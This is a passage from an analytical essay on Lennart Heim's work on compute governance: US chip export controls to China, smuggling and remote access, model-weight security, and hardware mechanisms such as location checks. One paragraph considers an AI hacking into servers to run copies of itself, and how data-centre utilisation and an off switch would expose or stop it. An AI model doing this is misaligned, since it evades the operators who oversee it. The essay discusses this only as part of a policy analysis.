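Nvidia next planned the B30A, a version of its newest chip, the B300, with half the computing power. Domino Theory cites Heim's analysis that it would exceed the Biden-era limit more than 12 times over. Trump had spoken of cutting the latest design's performance by 30% to 50%. Heim replied that chips improve so fast that a chip cut by this much would still belong to the same generation, and that it would have to be several times slower to be meaningfully worse. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) noted that the B30A would also cost half as much as the B300. A Chinese buyer could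 then get the same computing power for the same money by buying twice as many chips, and would lose little except space and some efficiency.

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, an older chip but still more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, published in January 2026 by BIS, the bureau that runs the controls, set out the new policy. BIS would consider licences case by case, and total shipments of each type of chip to China could not exceed half of what American customers had bought.

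China can buy at most half as many H200 chips as Nvidia has sold to American customers. The think tank CNAS (2026), in an analysis that draws partly on Heim's earlier work on the controls, estimates that Nvidia has sold about 2 million H200s in total. China's limit would be 1 million if all of them had gone to American customers, and 850,000 if 85% had, as CNAS assumes. The limit will hardly rise, because American purchases have levelled off as buyers moved to newer chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the limit at about 890,000, including a similar AMD chip.

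The H200 sales allowed under the American cap would equal more than four times Huawei's expected 2025 output, even if an Ascend were as good as an H200. Actual imports may be much lower because, according to MERICS, Beijing has let only a few important AI companies buy the chip. If so, the Chinese government is limiting sales more than the American cap is.

### Can China make its own?

In the largest known failure of the controls, Huawei used a Chinese intermediary to get TSMC to make about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. According to Heim's RAND commentary, the dies had the combined computing power of roughly 1 million H100s. By comparison, the highest estimates of smuggled chips at the time were in the tens of thousands.

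This figure is hard to reconcile with the compute gap. Pilz and colleagues counted 110,000 H100-equivalents in China. Their coverage was 10% to 20%, so the true total would be between 550,000 and 1.1 million. Huawei's dies alone could supply about as much. Either most of those dies hadn't been made into working chips by March 2025, or the count missed much of China's compute.

HBM may explain part of this, because an AI chip needs memory as well as dies. In 2026 Epoch AI identified HBM as the bottleneck in Chinese production. In spring 2025 Heim wrote that Chinese companies had stockpiled enough HBM for the next few years, after news of the coming restrictions leaked five months early. But that August he said China was struggling to get HBM and couldn't yet make even HBM3, a generation that Nvidia was already moving beyond. Epoch AI's finding supports his later statement. It also strengthens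 the case against selling the H200, which comes with HBM.

Heim would rather see the US sell finished chips than the means to make them. He said that if he were running China, he would ask for high-bandwidth memory before H20 chips, and that sales of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would alarm him far more. But AI chips can also be made with older lithography tools, which the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned about in June 2026. Chinese factories already make chips at around 7 nanometres without the newest machines, so banning only those machines can't stop them from making more. According to the RAND commentary, Chinese companies under restrictions also got around equipment controls by building physical bridges to advanced equipment in neighbouring plants that the rules didn't cover.

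### Self-reliance and leakage

Heim thinks China would pursue self-reliance in chips with or without export controls, because it regards a domestic chip industry as an existential priority. Supporters of chip sales argue that controls push China to build its own industry. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wanted to sell enough chips to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Heim argues that phone chips drive much of the progress in manufacturing, so Huawei's factories would improve even if nobody bought its AI chips. He regards switching from Nvidia's software as a one-time effort, which Google and others have already made. He adds that Volkswagen's long success in China didn't stop the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

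These replies show that chip sales probably wouldn't stop Chinese self-reliance, but they leave open whether the controls have sped it up. Heim himself said that Chinese cloud companies were buying Ascend chips as a hedge because they didn't know when the US would cut them off, and he granted that Huawei's software would be worse if fewer people used it. His case depends more on timing. He said that if AI won't be decisive for five years, selling today's chips matters little, because much better ones will have replaced them by then. But he thinks AI could be a very big deal sooner, and he doesn't want to add to China's compute in the meantime.

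Leakage is the more damaging objection. On the January 2025 podcast, Goodrich described a data centre that somebody had built only to pass Nvidia's inspection and emptied once the inspectors left. Heim never claimed that the controls would stop every leak. He called smuggling restrictions sand in the gears and wanted more of it, because higher costs still slow China down. That defence is reasonable if the leaks are small, but in November 2026 Erich Grunewald estimated that smuggling and remote access together supply almost half of China's AI compute. If the counts from March 2025 had missed a share that large, the American lead of 5 to 8 times would shrink to roughly 2.5 to 4 times.

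Smuggling and remote access need different responses. In January 2025 Heim described remote access as a problem that the Diffusion Framework didn't solve. By August he recommended it as an alternative to selling the H20, since renting was legal, earned American companies money and let the US cut off a customer with military links. That works only if providers know who their customers are and the government is willing to act. The Commerce Department issued a new rule in November 2026, and it is too early to tell whether it will reduce the leakage.

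## What limits does he see in compute governance, and what does he propose beyond it?

Heim has said since at least 2023 that even export controls without any leaks would weaken over time, because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model of a given quality. He treats control over compute as a way to gain time, which governments and companies then have to use well.

### How capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens as training gets cheaper. Better chips give more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give more performance per operation. If a developer spends i dollars on training compute, the hardware function f_h converts the money into operations and the algorithmic function f_a converts the operations into performance p:

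p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, so the same money buys a better model.

In the data they cite, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together with the two-year doubling in computation per dollar, this would make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell about 3.8-fold a year, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

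Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train, and efficiency then improves tenfold, which would take a little under two years at that rate. A developer with $10 million now has exactly enough to train it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer with $1 billion already had the capability, but can now train a model that would have cost $10 billion, which they call the performance effect. The richer developer still has 100 times as much effective compute. If error falls as C^(−0.05), its error is about 21% lower than the smaller developer's, both before and after the improvement.

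Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually encounter new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will reach them later. These investors have also raised their spending faster than everyone else and stopped publishing their best algorithms, which widens their lead.

There are several exceptions. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling, near which a bigger budget hardly helps and followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Some dangerous models may also be small and specialised. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, so a modest laboratory might build a hazardous biological tool before any frontier company does. A leader can also train a dangerous model without noticing, and a malicious user can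 then be the first to discover what it can do. If the leaders slow down to work on safety, their lead shrinks.

### What to do with the time

Pilz and colleagues base their policy advice on the delay between the leader's discovery and everyone else's access. They want governments to watch the largest clusters and require the clusters' users to test models for dangerous capabilities and share the results. Society can then prepare. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes it harder to build a pathogen even if many people have a model that can design one. Leading developers can use their stronger models to find software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models.

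This works only where defence can keep up. Even a very capable protein model, for example, might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. In such cases they think governments may have to prevent the capability from spreading at all, but they doubt that even strict global oversight of compute would fully succeed.

Heim discussed the same problem in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin worried that people would eventually be able to train a dangerous model on a home computer, and that policing every computer would be impractical and invasive. The interview's introduction puts that capability only a decade or two away. Heim replied that keeping people away from a capability forever was a very demanding goal, and that compute controls would delay access by some years.

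Wiblin then imagined "sentinel" AIs that fight off hostile ones across the internet, too fast for humans to follow. Heim thought defence might be more manual. He also expected that most people wouldn't want to misuse AI, just as most people who could buy a gun don't want to shoot anyone. The comparison is reassuring about ordinary crime but not about engineered pathogens, because one attacker might be enough.

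Heim said somebody would notice if an AI hacked into servers to run copies of itself. Data centres try to keep their machines busy, at 80% or more by his guess, so the AI would displace paying customers' work. He also said he might want data centres to have a big red off switch, although their operators compete on staying online.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which Heim wrote with Jamie Bernardi and three others, develops the idea of preparing society. By adaptation they mean reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent. Measures can help people avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be prosecuting attackers, patching the hospital's software and keeping backups that let it reopen quickly. Adaptation still works when there are many developers, and it doesn't restrict beneficial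 uses. But it is much harder to organise than a rule on chips, because every hospital has to install its own patches, while a chip rule has to bind only a few companies.

### Published and stolen weights

A developer that publishes its model weights removes the delay. In the example above, the developer with $10 million could download the $100 million model today instead of waiting two years. Pilz and colleagues call this spread immediate and irreversible. A company that keeps the weights and sells access to the model can still add safeguards or cut off a user. Pilz and colleagues grant that open weights let independent researchers examine a model, but they would rather give those researchers controlled access.

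In a 2026 letter on open-weight models, Microsoft argues the opposite. It compares open weights to open-source software, which large technology companies and the US military rely on, and says that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. These benefits may well be large, but a release still can't be undone. The 2023 argument is strongest for a frontier model with an ability that defenders haven't prepared for. It gets weaker once many developers can afford to train an equivalent model, since withholding the weights then does little to delay others from getting the same ability.

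Theft has the same effect as publication, except that the thief may keep the model secret. It also bypasses compute thresholds and chip bans, because the thief needs only enough chips to run the model.

Heim wrote about this danger in 2022 with Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic at the time. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, they were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they thought could cause human extinction if careless developers built it. They expected states to try to steal it for military advantage, for profit or out of fear that a rival would build it first. Chinese hackers had already targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013.

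They thought AI developers were badly placed to resist attacks. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The Linux kernel, just one part of the underlying system, has over 20 million lines of code. People are usually easier to exploit than software. In 2020 hackers, probably teenagers, took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates by manipulating a few employees. At the other extreme, states paid millions of dollars for the Pegasus spyware, which could take full control of an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

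Ladish and Heim advised AI companies to start early, because security is hard to add later. The cheap measures they recommended were up-to-date devices, end-to-end encryption and strong multi-factor authentication. Staff would also need training and background checks, and strategically important companies should eventually be as secure as national governments. They also warned chip suppliers and AI governance researchers, who might hold information that a state wants.

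A commenter who had worked at two large technology companies doubted that this would work against states. The commenter wrote that even American intelligence agencies haven't caught every mole, and that good security slows careful developers down while careless ones move ahead. Another reader objected that little important AI research spreads through espionage. That may be true of ideas, which researchers often publish or take to a new job, but rivals have much more reason to steal weights that a company keeps private.

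In a February 2024 talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that Anthropic's whole security team had consisted of two part-time people when the essay came out. Heim was also pessimistic in the 2023 interview, calling the state of security terrible. He guessed that somebody could probably listen in on iPhone conversations for $100 million, even after Apple's years of work. A price that high still protects everyone except the most important targets, which would include the weights of a frontier model.

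### Building rules into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip or its firmware that reports or limits how or where someone uses the chip. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that policymakers love such ideas and assume they will simply work. He would mostly reuse existing security features, because new ones tend to have flaws.

In a 2024 blog post, he recommended starting with the threat, working out what assurance would address it, and only then choosing a mechanism. If the threat is that a reseller in an approved country smuggles chips into China, the useful assurance is that each chip is still where the exporter said it would be. A meter that counts operations wouldn't provide that. He also asked what hardware would add to software or ordinary export controls, since changing a chip takes years and its owner can physically attack it. He accepted that chips can't distinguish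 good AI from bad, because a chip multiplies the same kinds of numbers whether the model will be used to design medicines or weapons. People still have to decide which uses to allow.

Heim also co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper, with Kulp, Gonzales and others. It explores technical features that could exempt some advanced chips from American export controls. One idea was a chip that needs a renewable licence to keep working. Another was a chip that connects at high speed only to a fixed set of others, so that a buyer can't combine many small purchases into a large cluster. These features would complement export controls without replacing them. That is compatible with the blog post, though the working paper presents a more hopeful view of what hardware could add.

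*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the problems that engineers still have to solve. The mechanisms would need to resist tampering, possibly by states, avoid leaking the chip owner's secrets, and work across many different chips and networks.

Cloud computing avoids some of these problems. Heim said in the interview that a customer who rents a chip never touches it, and the provider can reset its firmware when the rental ends. The provider can also cut off a dangerous user, so he favoured "safe havens" of AI compute, run by operators that governments trust. This would concentrate much power in those operators, a danger he and his co-authors stressed in their 2024 case for governing compute.

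### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Checking a chip's location is a modest use of hardware that addresses a clear threat, smuggling. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting its secret key or otherwise faking the signature.

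The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have ended up in forbidden places. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could track the chips. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

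The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Chips wouldn't have to send signals, and periodic audits at the buyer's site could be enough. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the emptied data centre that Goodrich described supports the point.

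In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. China objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that his was the last approval they needed to be added to the defence bill. One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. As of December 5, none of the three measures was law.

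Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they wouldn't affect remote access. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips are where they should be, and only the cloud provider can tell who is using them.

### Verifying an international agreement

Heim suggested in the 2023 interview that a new international agency might run a "compute bank", a group of data centres, and control who could use them. He modelled the idea on the nuclear fuel bank, which supplies reactor fuel so that countries don't need to enrich their own. He offered the compute bank as an extreme example. A more ordinary treaty would leave data centres under national control, and each side would need to check how the other was using its own.

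*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms that governments could use for this or for domestic regulation.

| Mechanism | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Number of chips and hours of use | Deployable now | They miss privately owned data centres |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like AI training | Deployable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
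| Power monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Deployable now for rough detection | Climate simulations can look similar |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has run | Needs research and development | No working prototype exists |

The methods that are ready to use depend on cooperation or give only rough information. For example, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but a state that wanted to cheat would disguise its training. A treaty between rivals most needs tools such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and those are the least mature.

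An AI chip has room for security hardware. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across an H100, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, using at most 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, as Kulp and colleagues noted, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner who controls the firmware could probably interfere with them. Ansari thinks a treaty could work the way nuclear inspections do, by accepting hardware that reveals tampering even if it can't prevent it.

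Ansari complains that the literature on these mechanisms comes almost entirely from policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists who neglect the underlying technology. That criticism is unfair to Heim, a computer engineer whose 2024 blog post raised many of the same doubts. It is fairer to the wider field and to some proposals Heim has put his name to. For instance, the plan for several parties to jointly unlock large training runs depends on secure hardware that nobody has built.

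Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. If the firms began now, the mechanisms would be in place in 2032 at the earliest. If training also kept getting 3.6 times cheaper each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would by then cost about $1 million. The mechanisms would then have to cover far more computers than in current plans.
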